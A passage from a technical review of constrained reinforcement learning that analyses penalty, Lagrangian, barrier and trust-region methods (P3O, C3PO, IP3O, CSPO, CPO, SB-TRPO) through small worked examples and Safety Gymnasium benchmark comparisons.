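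This is good evidence that a fixed quadratic penalty can give a steadier final policy than a learned multiplier. It is weaker evidence about escaping local optima. The theorem's conditions exclude poor local optima, for the same reason as in Fatkhullin and colleagues' result. A search over the motor's speed alone does not meet those conditions, because no single speed reproduces a mixture of 1 and 3. The experiments compare two methods that both tolerate violation during training, and do not include a hard constraint method.

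### Guarantees of feasibility alone

Without hidden convexity, the guarantees for penalties are much weaker. Tessler and colleagues' convergence proof for Reward Constrained Policy Optimization has two parts. The first shows that the policy and the multiplier converge to a fixed point with probability 1 if the updates remain bounded and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates. Each sequence of step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, and the multiplier's step must become negligible compared with the policy's. For example, steps of $k^{-0.6}$ for the policy and $1/k$ for the multiplier after $k$ updates satisfy these conditions.

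The second part shows that the fixed point is feasible, assuming that every local minimum of the cost is feasible. The motor satisfies this assumption because its cost has no local minimum above zero. The theorem therefore applies at least loosely, and a search that ends at $x=1$ with a multiplier of 0.3 is consistent with it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that stricter assumptions such as convexity might ensure an optimal solution but do not hold in practice.

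If the assumption fails, a penalty may not even restore safety. Suppose the shaking eased slightly at a speed of 1.5, giving the cost a local minimum of 0.5 there. Raising the multiplier would hold a search more firmly at that minimum, because every small change in speed would increase the cost. The multiplier would reach its cap with the motor still shaking.

The practical algorithm trains the policy on discounted cost, which a value network can estimate, but updates the multiplier using the real constraint, such as a limit on average torque or on the probability of a crash. It therefore also requires every local minimum of the discounted cost to satisfy the real constraint. Otherwise, the penalty could steer the policy to a local minimum that violates it.

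Tessler and colleagues also compared the learned multiplier with fixed weights on six simulated robots, with average torque limited to 25 per cent. On HalfCheetah, where a fixed weight of 0.1 wiped out the reward, the learned multiplier gave a reward of 1,547, but its torque was slightly over the limit, at 26.7 per cent. On Walker2d, the fixed weight of 0.1 gave a higher reward than the learned multiplier (824 against 592) and lower torque. The researchers tried only four fixed weights (0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100) and could easily have missed a better one in the wide gaps between them, so the comparison shows little more than that a good weight is hard to guess.

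### When no fixed weighting works

Penalties can fail even if the learner solves every penalised problem perfectly. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three locations, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ the agent must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$. From either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible at $R_0$.

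Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Now replace the requirements with rewards, so that a step at $R_0$ earns 1, a step at $R_1$ earns $\lambda_1$ and a step at $R_2$ earns $\lambda_2$:

- If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to $R_0$ every other step. It spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the other two.
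- If the larger weight exceeds 1 and belongs to $R_1$, the best policy stays at $R_1$ for ever. The same holds for $R_2$.
- If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same and every policy is optimal, including the worst.

No choice of weights singles out a policy that meets the requirements. The gap between the constrained problem and its dual is zero, and the optimal multipliers are $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, but knowing them does not help find the policy. The dock robot had the same difficulty at a multiplier of 2. Local optima do not cause this difficulty. An ordinary reward-maximising problem always has a deterministic solution, but a constrained problem may need a random one. When it does, several policies must be tied at the optimal multiplier.

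The example rules out weighted sums of rewards, but some other penalties still work. Suppose the agent's penalty is $\kappa$ for each unit by which its long-run share of time at $R_1$ or $R_2$ falls short of a third, and zero otherwise. Every unit of shortfall frees at most one unit of time for $R_0$, so for any $\kappa$ above 1 the agent does best by spending a third of its time in each place. This is again the exact penalty. Because it depends on totals over the whole run, it is not a fixed reward for each step. An algorithm has to recompute the per-step penalty from the current policy's totals, as P3O and PGP do.

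### Adding the multipliers to the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the weighted rewards and change the policy instead. They give it the current multipliers as an extra input, so that one network contains a policy for every weighting. Their method has two phases:

1. In training, the algorithm samples states and multipliers together and teaches the network to maximise the correspondingly weighted reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm will do, and the multipliers follow no update rule in this phase.
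2. In use, the multipliers start at zero. After every few steps, each one rises if the agent has fallen short of its requirement and falls if it has exceeded it, and the agent acts on the new values.

The multipliers act as a memory because, as long as none of them hits zero, $\lambda_1$ is proportional to the agent's accumulated shortfall in time at $R_1$. When the shortfall grows large enough, the agent goes to $R_1$ and stays until it has made up the time. In a run with updates every ten steps, the policy switched between always leaving $R_1$ and always staying there. Neither behaviour meets the requirements, but the agent's share of time at $R_1$ averaged a third.

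Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the resulting trajectory satisfies every requirement in the long run with probability 1. Its expected average reward falls short of the best feasible value by at most $\eta_\lambda B^2/2$, where $\eta_\lambda$ is the multiplier's step size and $B$ bounds how far a single step's reward can be from its required average. They assume that Slater's condition holds, that the rewards observed between updates are unbiased estimates, and that the agent always follows a policy that maximises the weighted reward.

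An ordinary primal-dual method switches in the same way, but it has to relearn its policy each time the multipliers change. In the three-location example, $\lambda_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. During that delay, the multiplier kept growing and the agent kept missing its requirement. Stopping the method at an arbitrary moment yields one of the two extreme policies.

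The researchers also tested the augmented policy on a square area with four regions, in which the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The task had no further reward to maximise, so it tested only feasibility.

A long-run guarantee suits monitoring better than collision avoidance, because an agent that neglects a region for a while can make up for it later, but it cannot make up for a crash. The theorem also does not apply when the cost limit is zero, because Slater's condition then fails.

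State augmentation also doesn't remove local optima. Suppose the motor's controller learned a speed for each weight by a local search from $x=0$. It would learn to run at 4 for weights below 1/4 and at 1 for weights above 1/4. In use, the multiplier would start at zero, and the motor would overheat at 4 until the multiplier passed 1/4. The motor would then drop to a speed of 1 and stay there. If the controller had instead learned the global maximiser for each weight, the motor would overheat for somewhat longer and then settle at 3.

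## Benchmark experiments that allow some cost

A motionless robot incurs no cost, so a cost limit of 25 cannot be what keeps it still. Experiments at this limit therefore mostly test how a method weighs cost during training. They are also relevant to a claim by Milosevic and colleagues, who argue that a policy usually does better if it stays clear of the limit until late in training and designed C3PO (Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization) to do this. Their claim seems to contradict the motor example, where the search escaped a poor optimum only by temporarily breaking the limit.

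### The case for approaching the limit slowly

Milosevic and colleagues illustrate their argument with a drawing but do not prove it. The argument depends on the shape of the feasible set. In the linear programme of a small CMDP, many methods reach the best feasible policy. With a neural network policy, the boundary of the feasible set is usually curved and non-convex, and approaching it too early "may result in higher sensitivity to local optima".

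The route they recommend is the central path, a standard idea from barrier methods. For each value of $t$, take the policy that maximises

$$J_r(\pi)-\frac1t\,D(\pi,\pi_0),$$

where $D$ is a distance from the starting policy $\pi_0$ that includes a barrier at the cost limit. When $t$ is small, the best choice stays near the start. As $t$ grows, the choices trace a curve through the interior of the feasible set and reach the limit only at the end.

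Suppose the dock robot always sets out, so that it earns $1+2x$ when it takes the fast route with probability $x$, and $x$ may not exceed 0.25. With a plain log barrier, the maximum of $1+2x+\frac1t\log(0.25-x)$ is at $x=0.25-1/(2t)$, which is 0.125 for $t=4$, 0.225 for $t=20$ and 0.2475 for $t=200$. A barrier method with a fixed $t$ therefore stops short of the best allowed value, 0.25, but the gap shrinks to zero if the method keeps increasing $t$ without bound.

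This problem has only one optimum, so the route makes no difference to where the search ends. An invented example with two parameters shows when it can. Let $c$ be a robot's cost, with a limit of 1, and let $y$, between 0 and 1, describe its gait. The reward is

$$r=2c+\tfrac12y^2-0.2y+k(1-c)\,y.$$

At the cost limit, the last term is zero. The best policy there has $y=1$ and a reward of 2.3, but $y=0$ is a local optimum with a reward of 2, because increasing $y$ raises the reward only once $y$ has passed 0.2. Suppose $k=0.4$ and the search starts at $c=0$ and $y=0$. Reward rises with $y$ while cost is low, so a search that stays at low cost until $y$ passes 0.2 ends with a reward of 2.3, while one that reaches the limit before then ends with a reward of 2.

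Suppose $k=-0.4$ and the search starts at $y=0.3$. At low cost, reward falls as $y$ rises, so the slow search lowers $y$ below 0.2 and gets stuck at 2. The fast search reaches the limit while $y$ is still above 0.2 and continues to 2.3. Approaching the limit slowly therefore helps in some landscapes and hurts in others, and only experiments can show which kind is more common in practice.

### From C-TRPO to C3PO

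C-TRPO, the trust region method from *Embedding Safety into RL*, was the first attempt to follow the central path with neural network policies. If the current policy has a budget of $b=d-J_c(\pi_k)$ left and an update is predicted to raise cost by $\Delta$, C-TRPO adds a multiple of

$$D_B=-u-\log(1-u),\qquad u=\Delta/b,$$

to the usual distance between policies. This term is tiny when the update uses little of the budget, 0.19 when it uses half, and infinite when it would use all of it. For a finite CMDP and very small steps, the theory behind C-TRPO shows that the updates follow the central path. Real training takes larger steps with estimated gradients, so it follows the path only roughly.

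C3PO avoids C-TRPO's computationally heavy second-order updates and its recovery step. $D_B$ increases with $u$, so capping $D_B$ also caps the share of the budget that one update may use. In C3PO, this cap becomes the share $w$ that an update may use before the penalty $\kappa$ applies. Setting $w=0.05$ corresponds to capping $D_B$ at about 0.0013.

The cost increase allowed in each update shrinks as the policy nears the limit. If a policy starts at zero cost under a limit of 25 and always uses its full allowance, it adds 1.25 in the first update and 1.19 in the second. About half the budget is left after 14 updates and a tenth after 45.

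P3O is the case $w=1$ and penalizes only predicted cost above the limit. C3PO is therefore a soft penalty method that starts penalizing predicted cost before it reaches the limit, and comparing it with P3O seems to be a direct test of the argument about timing.

### Results on eight tasks

Milosevic and colleagues trained each method on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks for 10 million steps, with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. Four of the tasks are locomotion tasks, in which a robot runs as fast as it can under a speed limit, and the other four are navigation tasks. The comparison includes two Lagrangian methods. PPO-Lagrangian adds a learned multiplier to PPO, and CPPO-PID adjusts the multiplier with a control rule meant to dampen its swings.

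The table gives mean final reward on five of the tasks, with mean cost in brackets.

| Method | RacecarCircle | PointGoal | PointPush | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 0.9 (13.1) | 5.7 (17.1) | 0.7 (14.1) | 3,020 (27.0, over) | 3,122 (21.2) |
| C3PO | 25.9 (5.0) | 23.8 (37.9, over) | 4.5 (20.2) | 2,458 (13.3) | 3,043 (15.0) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 30.9 (31.7, over) | 9.4 (22.5) | 0.6 (18.2) | 3,033 (23.2) | 3,210 (28.9, over) |
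| CPPO-PID | 8.1 (33.3, over) | 6.1 (21.8) | 1.0 (22.8) | 3,036 (26.5, over) | 3,205 (26.2, over) |
| CPO | 29.8 (23.1) | 20.4 (28.2, over) | 0.7 (28.9, over) | 2,824 (23.1) | 3,106 (25.1, over) |
| C-TRPO | 29.5 (20.2) | 19.3 (23.3) | 1.0 (25.3, over) | 2,841 (12.1) | 3,019 (13.2) |
| PPO, no constraint | 40.8 (200, over) | 26.6 (50.7, over) | 0.9 (42.9, over) | 6,583 (976, over) | 5,402 (887, over) |

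The gap between methods is clearest in RacecarCircle. P3O earned almost nothing, while C3PO, CPO and C-TRPO all earned more than 25 within the cost limit. P3O's reward varied by only about 0.1 across seeds, so one unlucky run does not explain the result. The two trust region methods, CPO and C-TRPO, which aim to keep every update feasible, did best, and P3O, the plain soft penalty, did worst.

P3O's policies on this task had an average cost of 13.1, well under the limit, where P3O applies no penalty. If cost stayed below the limit, P3O's update was the same as unconstrained PPO's, and PPO reached 40.8 from its own starting point. An early penalty may have pushed the policy into a region where reward itself has a poor local optimum. Cost may also swing from one batch of data to the next, so that the penalty keeps switching on even though the average is low. Or the policy may have become too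 predictable to explore. Running PPO from P3O's final policies would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

On PointGoal, C3PO earned four times the reward of P3O, but its cost of 37.9 exceeded the limit. The two methods have the same formula above the limit, so $w$ cannot be the reason C3PO's policies stayed there while P3O's ended at 17.1. The reason may be the weight $\kappa$, because Milosevic and colleagues used a linear schedule for C3PO's weight and the originally recommended settings for P3O. This difference matters because, as in the motor example, a weight that changes during training can reach optima that no fixed weight reaches. Milosevic and colleagues report no runs that vary $w$ alone, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether the timing of the penalty caused the improvement.

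On PointPush, only C3PO made noticeable progress, scoring 4.5, though its score varied widely between seeds. Unconstrained PPO scored just 0.9, so the other methods probably scored low because the task is hard rather than because they were stuck in a local optimum of the feasible set.

P3O was weak only on the navigation tasks. On Ant, it had the highest reward of any method within the cost limit, and on Humanoid it beat C3PO by 5,492 to 5,389, both well within the limit. On HalfCheetah, C3PO had lower reward than CPO, C-TRPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and used only about half of its permitted cost. The paper describes C3PO as consistently outperforming earlier PPO-style penalty methods on reward. This is true of the aggregate over tasks but not of every task, and the aggregate includes the two tasks where C3PO exceeded the limit, PointGoal and CarButton.

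No family of methods dominated. Among scores within the limit, C3PO had the best on two tasks (Hopper and PointPush) and CPPO-PID on two (Humanoid and CarButton), while P3O, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and C-TRPO each had the best on one. CPPO-PID's win on CarButton means little, because it was the only method to meet the limit there and its reward was −1.2. C3PO, C-TRPO and P3O each met the limit on six tasks. CPO met it on only three, but missed by less than one unit on two others.

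The penalty can also be too weak. P2BPO, another variant of PPO, uses a smoothed version of P3O's penalty. On CarButton, it earned a reward of 6.1, more than any other constrained method, but its cost was 125. Milosevic and colleagues suggest that the cost may be high because P2BPO has no coefficient to scale its penalty.

The paper also presents learning curves in which methods that stay feasible from early on finish with more reward than Lagrangian methods, which oscillate around the limit. It describes some of these examples as hand-picked. The curves show that early feasibility and high final reward can occur together, although many people assume that safety during training must reduce reward. But early feasibility may not cause the high reward, since a method that learns well might achieve both for some other reason.

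### Penalties that begin before the limit

Two later methods also price cost before the policy reaches the limit, but neither lets the penalty recede as C3PO does.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) begins with the example of a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path runs close to the water. A small bonus for low cost steers the robot onto a safer path, but a bonus that keeps growing as the robot moves further from danger can outweigh the reward for arriving, and then the robot never reaches the rock. The penalty causes this freeze, even if the constrained problem has no local optimum there.

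Their method, IP3O, uses a bonus that levels off. With $x$ for predicted cost minus the limit, the policy pays $\eta$ times

$$\begin{cases}x & x\ge0\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & x<0.\end{cases}$$

Above the limit, IP3O's penalty is the same as P3O's. Below it, the penalty rises with cost at a rate of $\eta e^{x/\alpha}$, where $x$ is the cost minus the limit, so the rate shrinks quickly as cost falls. Hazra and colleagues use $\eta=20$. One unit below the limit, the rate is 7.4 with $\alpha=1$ and 0.0009 with $\alpha=0.1$. For a motionless robot 25 units below the limit, it is practically zero with either value, so IP3O differs from P3O only close to the limit and leaves that robot just as free to move.

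Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions whenever $\eta$ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. The dock robot is a counterexample. Its multiplier is 2, and with $\eta=20$ and $\alpha=0.1$ the penalised optimum is where $20e^{x/0.1}=2$, which is 0.23 below the limit. The robot then takes the fast route 2 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent, and gets a reward of 1.04 instead of 1.5. The proof requires the penalty to be at least the multiplier times $x$, and this is false just under the limit. If the limit were 25, the same shortfall would hardly matter. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge in their supplementary material that the penalty restricts the reward the policy can reach.

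Hazra and colleagues compare learning curves for IP3O, CPO, P3O, IPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CPPO-PID and several projection methods, using a cost limit of 25. On the speed-limit tasks, they report that IP3O had better returns than the other methods that met the constraint. Two projection methods, FOCOPS and PCPO, had higher returns on Ant and HalfCheetah but exceeded the limit. Hazra and colleagues attribute the lower returns of P3O and IPO to the sharp change in gradient at the limit. This explanation is plausible but untested, since a badly chosen penalty weight would give the same curves.

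The setting $\alpha$ was 0.5 for the speed-limit tasks, 0.1 for Goal and Button, and 1 for a third suite of simulated robots. With $\alpha=0.1$, IP3O earned much more reward in the Goal tasks but frequently broke the cost limit. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 also raised both reward and violations on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Some of IP3O's advantage may therefore come from choosing a different trade-off between reward and violations for each suite. Training lasted 2.5 million steps, a quarter of the length used for C3PO, so methods that merely learn slowly would look worse.

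Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a log barrier that turns into a straight line just before the limit. If the policy is $s$ units below the limit, the price of extra cost is

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\tau s},\;\tau\Big\},$$

and it stays at $\tau$ above the limit. With $\tau=10$, for example, the price is 0.004 at 25 units below the limit, 0.1 at one unit, and 10 from 0.01 units onwards. Unlike an ordinary log barrier, this penalty still works when the policy is over the limit. It has the usual barrier bias, which the paper bounds by $1/\tau$ per constraint plus a term for an added exploration bonus.

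The bonus goes to actions that strongly affect cost, and only when the policy is near the limit. Yang and colleagues intend it to encourage exploration that stays feasible. But their formula ignores whether an action raises or lowers cost, so an action that sharply raises cost gets the same bonus as one that sharply lowers it.

They tested four speed-limit tasks with six seeds and set each limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. The limits range from 250 to 465, at least ten times the usual 25. The table compares their method with IPO and with TRPO-Lagrangian, a trust region method with a learned multiplier. Cost is again in brackets.

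| Task and limit | Preemptive penalty | TRPO-Lagrangian | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1,342 (239) | 1,307 (259, over) | 1,096 (247) |
| Walker, 333 | 3,572 (313) | 2,785 (295) | 3,138 (344, over) |
| Ant, 465 | 3,752 (449) | 3,444 (467, over) | 3,966 (505, over) |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,747 (432) | 3,303 (515, over) | 3,835 (476, over) |

The preemptive penalty had the highest return within the cost limit on all four tasks, including against four further baselines. The experiment does not compare it with CPO, a trust region method that enforces the limit, or with P3O, whose soft penalty starts at the limit. The comparison with TRPO-Lagrangian changes both the penalty and the exploration bonus. TRPO-Lagrangian's runs on HalfCheetah must also have varied widely, because the 95 per cent intervals are ±1,634 for return and ±294 for cost. Its average return of 3,303 may not be close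 to that of any run.

Yang and colleagues also state that, in any CMDP and from any starting policy, their method's total violation falls below that of Lagrangian methods by a gap that grows without bound. This can't be true in general, because if no action has any cost, neither method violates a constraint and the gap is zero.

### Stronger corrections after a violation

CSPO acts on the other side of the limit, using the slope-dependent correction to the multiplier described earlier. *CSPO* tested it on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The table shows four of them, with cost in brackets. APPO, one of the baselines, adds a quadratic penalty to a learned multiplier but does not adjust for the slope of the cost.

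| Method | PointGoal | PointButton | CarGoal | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.8 (23.7) | 10.2 (24.4) | 27.1 (24.0) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| APPO | 23.1 (24.3) | 9.0 (25.2, over) | 26.0 (25.0) | 1,230 (23.6) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.8 (22.0) | 9.1 (24.1) | 27.7 (26.8, over) | 607 (22.6) |
| CPO | 22.6 (26.9, over) | 7.0 (25.0) | 26.7 (27.4, over) | 1,639 (28.1, over) |
| C-TRPO | 19.3 (24.8) | 6.5 (28.9, over) | 23.1 (28.3, over) | 1,597 (23.2) |

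CSPO met the limit on all four tasks and earned the most among the methods that did. On Hopper it also beat P3O, which earned 1,255 at a cost of 24.4. The margins in navigation are small. On PointGoal, CSPO leads APPO by 0.7, but the uncertainty on CSPO's score is about 0.75, so most of the gain over PPO-Lagrangian could come from using any quadratic penalty.

On HalfCheetah, however, CSPO earned a reward of 2,008, less than CPPO-PID (2,798), C-TRPO (2,749) and FOCOPS (2,871), all of which stayed within the cost limit. CSPO's cost was only 15.5, and its reward varied by more than 400 in either direction.

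The strength of the correction, $\alpha$, was 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. A larger value restored safety faster on PointGoal but temporarily suppressed reward. This fits the motor example, where a strong correction turned the search back before it had crossed the unsafe region. The paper also proposes setting $\alpha$ automatically to the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, divided by the limit and capped at 1. With a limit of 25, a cost of 30 would give 0.2, and a cost of 50 or more would give 1.

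Besides final scores, *CSPO* measures how many epochs a policy needs to get back within the limit after a violation, and how much of its reward it keeps on the way. On Ant, CSPO took 3.6 epochs on average to recover where cost changed slowly with the parameters and 5.3 where it changed quickly. On Humanoid the figures were 2.3 and 6.2. In these cases, and on HalfCheetah, the policy kept between 99 and 104 per cent of its reward. This measure should show whether a recovery rule makes policies stall by discarding rewarding behaviour, so the same breakdown would be useful for CPO's recovery step.

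The results also show that a method labelled "hard" can still exceed its limit in practice. IPO uses a log barrier, yet it finished over the limit on eight of the nine tasks in *CSPO* and on three of four in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. The barrier needs a feasible start and accurate cost estimates, which neural network training does not guarantee.

### Why a low score is hard to interpret

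Several methods and tasks appear both in *CSPO* and in the study by Milosevic and colleagues, with the same limit and the same number of seeds. For some methods, the results are very different:

| Method and task | Milosevic and colleagues | *CSPO* |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal | 9.4 (22.5) | 21.8 (22.0) |
| PPO-Lagrangian, HalfCheetah | 3,033 (23.2) | 1,841 (24.6) |
| PPO-Lagrangian, Hopper | 240 (38.8, over) | 607 (22.6) |
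| P3O, Hopper | 1,633 (14.6) | 1,255 (24.4) |
| CPPO-PID, PointGoal | 6.1 (21.8) | 6.4 (25.1, over) |
| C-TRPO, PointGoal | 19.3 (23.3) | 19.3 (24.8) |

On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian's reward was more than twice as high in one study as in the other, at almost the same cost. The difference of 12.4 is six times CSPO's lead over PPO-Lagrangian on the same task. On HalfCheetah the order of the two studies is reversed, so neither had a version of the method that was better on both tasks. The studies summarise their runs differently, since *CSPO* averages over the last 100 epochs and drops the most extreme values, but this alone is unlikely to explain a factor of two. Differences in settings such as the multiplier's starting value and step size are a more likely cause.

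The same kind of method scored much higher on PointGoal in the second study than the 9.4 reported in the first. The problem and the limit were the same, so different tuning was apparently enough to avoid whatever held the first policy back. The 9.4 could still reflect a local optimum, because different settings can lead a search into different basins.

Oscillation can lower a score too. In the study by Milosevic and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Hopper was 38.8 ± 36.4. If some runs were far over the limit when training stopped and others were recovering from a violation, the average reward of 240 is weak evidence of where any of them would have settled. Averaging over the last 100 epochs smooths out these swings but mixes safe and unsafe policies, so a mean cost just under 25 does not guarantee that the final policy is feasible.

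CPPO-PID's result on PointGoal is stronger evidence because it appeared in both studies. CPPO-PID earned about 6 in each, while C-TRPO earned 19.3 in each at a similar cost, so better policies existed at roughly the same level of safety. Seed noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap in both. However, the two studies may have used similar default settings, and neither continued training CPPO-PID's final policies with C-TRPO's update rule, which would have helped show whether CPPO-PID had stalled or reached a local optimum.

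## A constructed case and benchmark experiments that allow no cost

Benchmark scores could not show whether CPPO-PID had stalled or had reached a local optimum, but a proof can settle that question in a small enough problem. Wagner and colleagues give such a proof for CPO at a cost limit of zero. Their study, first posted in December 2025, also introduces Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO). In their proof, CPO fails because of its recovery steps, which SB-TRPO omits.

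### A safe route past an unsafe action

In their Example 1, the only route to the reward passes through a state where one action is unsafe. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes the route and $q$ the probability that it then chooses the safe action. With a reward of 1 for the safe action, a cost of 1 for the unsafe one and a discount factor of 0.9,

$$J_r=0.9\,pq,\qquad J_c=0.9\,p(1-q).$$

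The best safe policy, $p=q=1$, earns 0.9. If the agent starts with $p=0.3$, CPO can never earn more than 0.27. This holds for an idealised CPO, which knows the exact reward and cost of every policy and limits the divergence in each state instead of the average over states. The proof takes four steps:

1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the current policy sometimes takes. If $p$ and $q$ start strictly between 0 and 1, every later policy in the sequence therefore keeps them there.
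2. Cost is zero only if $p=0$ or $q=1$. The trust region thus never contains a feasible policy, and every update is a recovery step.
3. A recovery step minimises $p(1-q)$. Because the trust region limits the change in each state separately, the step lowers $p$ and raises $q$ as far as it can.
4. So $p$ never rises above 0.3, and the reward, $0.9\,pq$, stays below 0.27.

The outcome can be much worse than 0.27. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent starts with $q=0.5$ and the trust region has size $\delta=0.1$. After three updates, the agent would choose the safe action 98 per cent of the time, but it takes the route in only 3 of 10,000 episodes. It has learned to avoid the state before it could use the safe action there.

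This is a stall, because none of these policies is feasible and so none can be a local optimum of the constrained problem. Better policies are also close by. Raising $q$ alone increases reward and lowers cost, and once $q$ is near 1, raising $p$ adds reward at almost no cost. The limit of the sequence, $p=0$ and $q=1$, is not a local optimum either, because taking the route slightly more often from there is safe and increases reward. The dock robot under a zero limit, by contrast, was at a local optimum.

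A fixed soft penalty would get this agent to the reward. The penalised objective is $0.9\,p\,\big(q-\lambda(1-q)\big)$, which always increases with $q$, and increases with $p$ once $q$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. At a weight of 9, the agent takes the route less and less often until it chooses the safe action 90 per cent of the time, and then takes it more often. With a very large weight, $p$ may be so small by the time $q$ reaches the threshold that the gradient, which is proportional to $p$, hardly changes the policy.

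The proof does not apply directly to practical implementations of CPO, which use a linear approximation to predict cost. This approximation can reach zero inside the trust region even though the true cost cannot. With exact gradients, such an implementation would leave recovery in this example as soon as the unsafe action had become rare, and could then raise $p$ again. Example 1 shows that recovery steps can cause a stall in principle, but experiments are needed to determine whether they do so in robot training. Noisy estimates also matter there, because an agent that has stopped taking the route also stops collecting data about it.

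### Asking for part of the possible cost reduction

SB-TRPO requires each update to reduce cost, but not by as much as possible. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region around $\pi_k$. The idealised update is

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{s.t.}\quad J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big),$$

with the new policy again confined to the trust region. The safety bias $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\beta=1$ the update must reach $c_k^*$, and the method is CPO with a limit of zero, recovery steps included. At $\beta=0.75$ it must achieve three quarters of the possible reduction and can use the remaining freedom to earn reward. Some policy always meets this condition, so the method needs no separate recovery phase.

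Wagner and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that the idealised update attains the optimal reward for $\beta$ below 1. The illustrative numbers show why this works in Example 1. Both rules raise $q$ equally fast, so the table lists $q$ once.

| Updates | $q$, both rules | $p$, CPO | Reward, CPO | $p$, $\beta=0.75$ | Reward, $\beta=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
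| 1 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

With $\beta=0.75$ the agent also takes the route less often at first. But each update can always leave at least a quarter of the current cost, and the factor by which one update can cut the probability of the unsafe action grows as that action becomes rarer. The third update divides this probability by almost five, which alone reduces the cost by more than required, so $p$ can rise. For any $\beta$ below 1, $p$ can eventually rise, because the factor grows without bound. At $\beta=1$ it never can, because the largest possible reduction always includes lowering $p$.

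SB-TRPO therefore differs from both CPO and a plain penalty. It aims for zero cost and, like a penalty method, allows unsafe policies along the way. But its idealised update never lets cost rise, whereas a penalty can push a search through an unsafe region by accepting more cost for a while. In the example of the motor that shakes at speeds between 1 and 2, a search that starts at rest has zero cost, so no reduction is possible and the condition becomes $J_c(\pi)\le0$. Small steps then take the motor to a speed of 1 and no further, whatever the value of $\beta$. The guarantee of Theorem 1 does not extend to policy classes like this one, where the obstacle is a true local optimum.

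Wagner and colleagues sometimes explain CPO's failures differently, saying that it gets stuck in trivially safe places, such as corners without hazards, where any gain in reward requires a temporary violation. If every gain did require a violation, the corner would be a local optimum of the constrained problem, and SB-TRPO could not leave it either. But a $\beta$ below 1 can keep the policy from rushing into the corner.

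### The practical update and its guarantee

The practical algorithm cannot search over policies, so it combines two steps. $\Delta_r$ is the trust region step with the highest predicted reward and $\Delta_c$ the one with the lowest predicted cost. The parameters move by

$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\,\Delta_r+\mu\,\Delta_c,\qquad \mu=\frac{u+\beta v}{u+v},$$

where $u$ is the predicted rise in cost from the reward step and $v$ the predicted fall in cost from the cost step, and $\mu$ is zero if the formula gives a negative number. This is the smallest share of the cost step that delivers the required reduction. For example, if the cost step would lower cost by 2, the reward step would raise it by 1, and $\beta=0.75$, the update has to lower cost by 1.5 and $\mu$ is 0.83. If the reward step leaves cost unchanged, $\mu$ is 0.75. If the reward step alone lowers cost by 1.5 or more, the update follows reward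 only.

The guarantee for this algorithm, Theorem 2, is local. A sufficiently small step along $\Delta$ lowers cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero. If $\beta$ is below 1 and the cost-reducing step is at most 90 degrees from the reward gradient, a small enough step also does not lower reward. The proof expands reward and cost to first order and bounds the remainder, which shrinks with the square of the step size. The theorem does not cover where training ends, and it does not protect reward when reducing cost conflicts with increasing reward, which is when a robot is most likely to give up its task.

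Training also departs from the theorem because gradients are estimated from samples. On Car Circle, where a car earns reward for driving fast around a circle while staying inside a boundary, policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes became unsafe again temporarily. While a policy is in the safe set, the update rule doesn't depend on how close the policy is to the edge of that set.

### Results at a limit of zero

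Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with eleven methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. Six are navigation tasks at level 2, which has the most hazards, and two are speed-limit tasks for the Hopper and Swimmer robots. Each method trained for 20 million steps with five seeds. The baselines used the SafePO library's default settings, except that the cost limit was set to zero, and SB-TRPO used $\beta=0.75$ throughout.

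Average reward and cost can be the same for a policy that is slightly unsafe in every episode and one that is rarely but badly unsafe. The study therefore also reports a *safety probability*, the share of episodes without a single unsafe step, and a *safe reward*, the average return when every unsafe episode counts as zero. The table gives safe reward on three navigation tasks, with safety probability in brackets.

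| Method | Car Circle | Point Goal | Car Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 (0.99) | 1.6 (0.68) | 1.4 (0.66) |
| CPO | 0.96 (0.99) | −1.3 (0.86) | −0.73 (0.82) |
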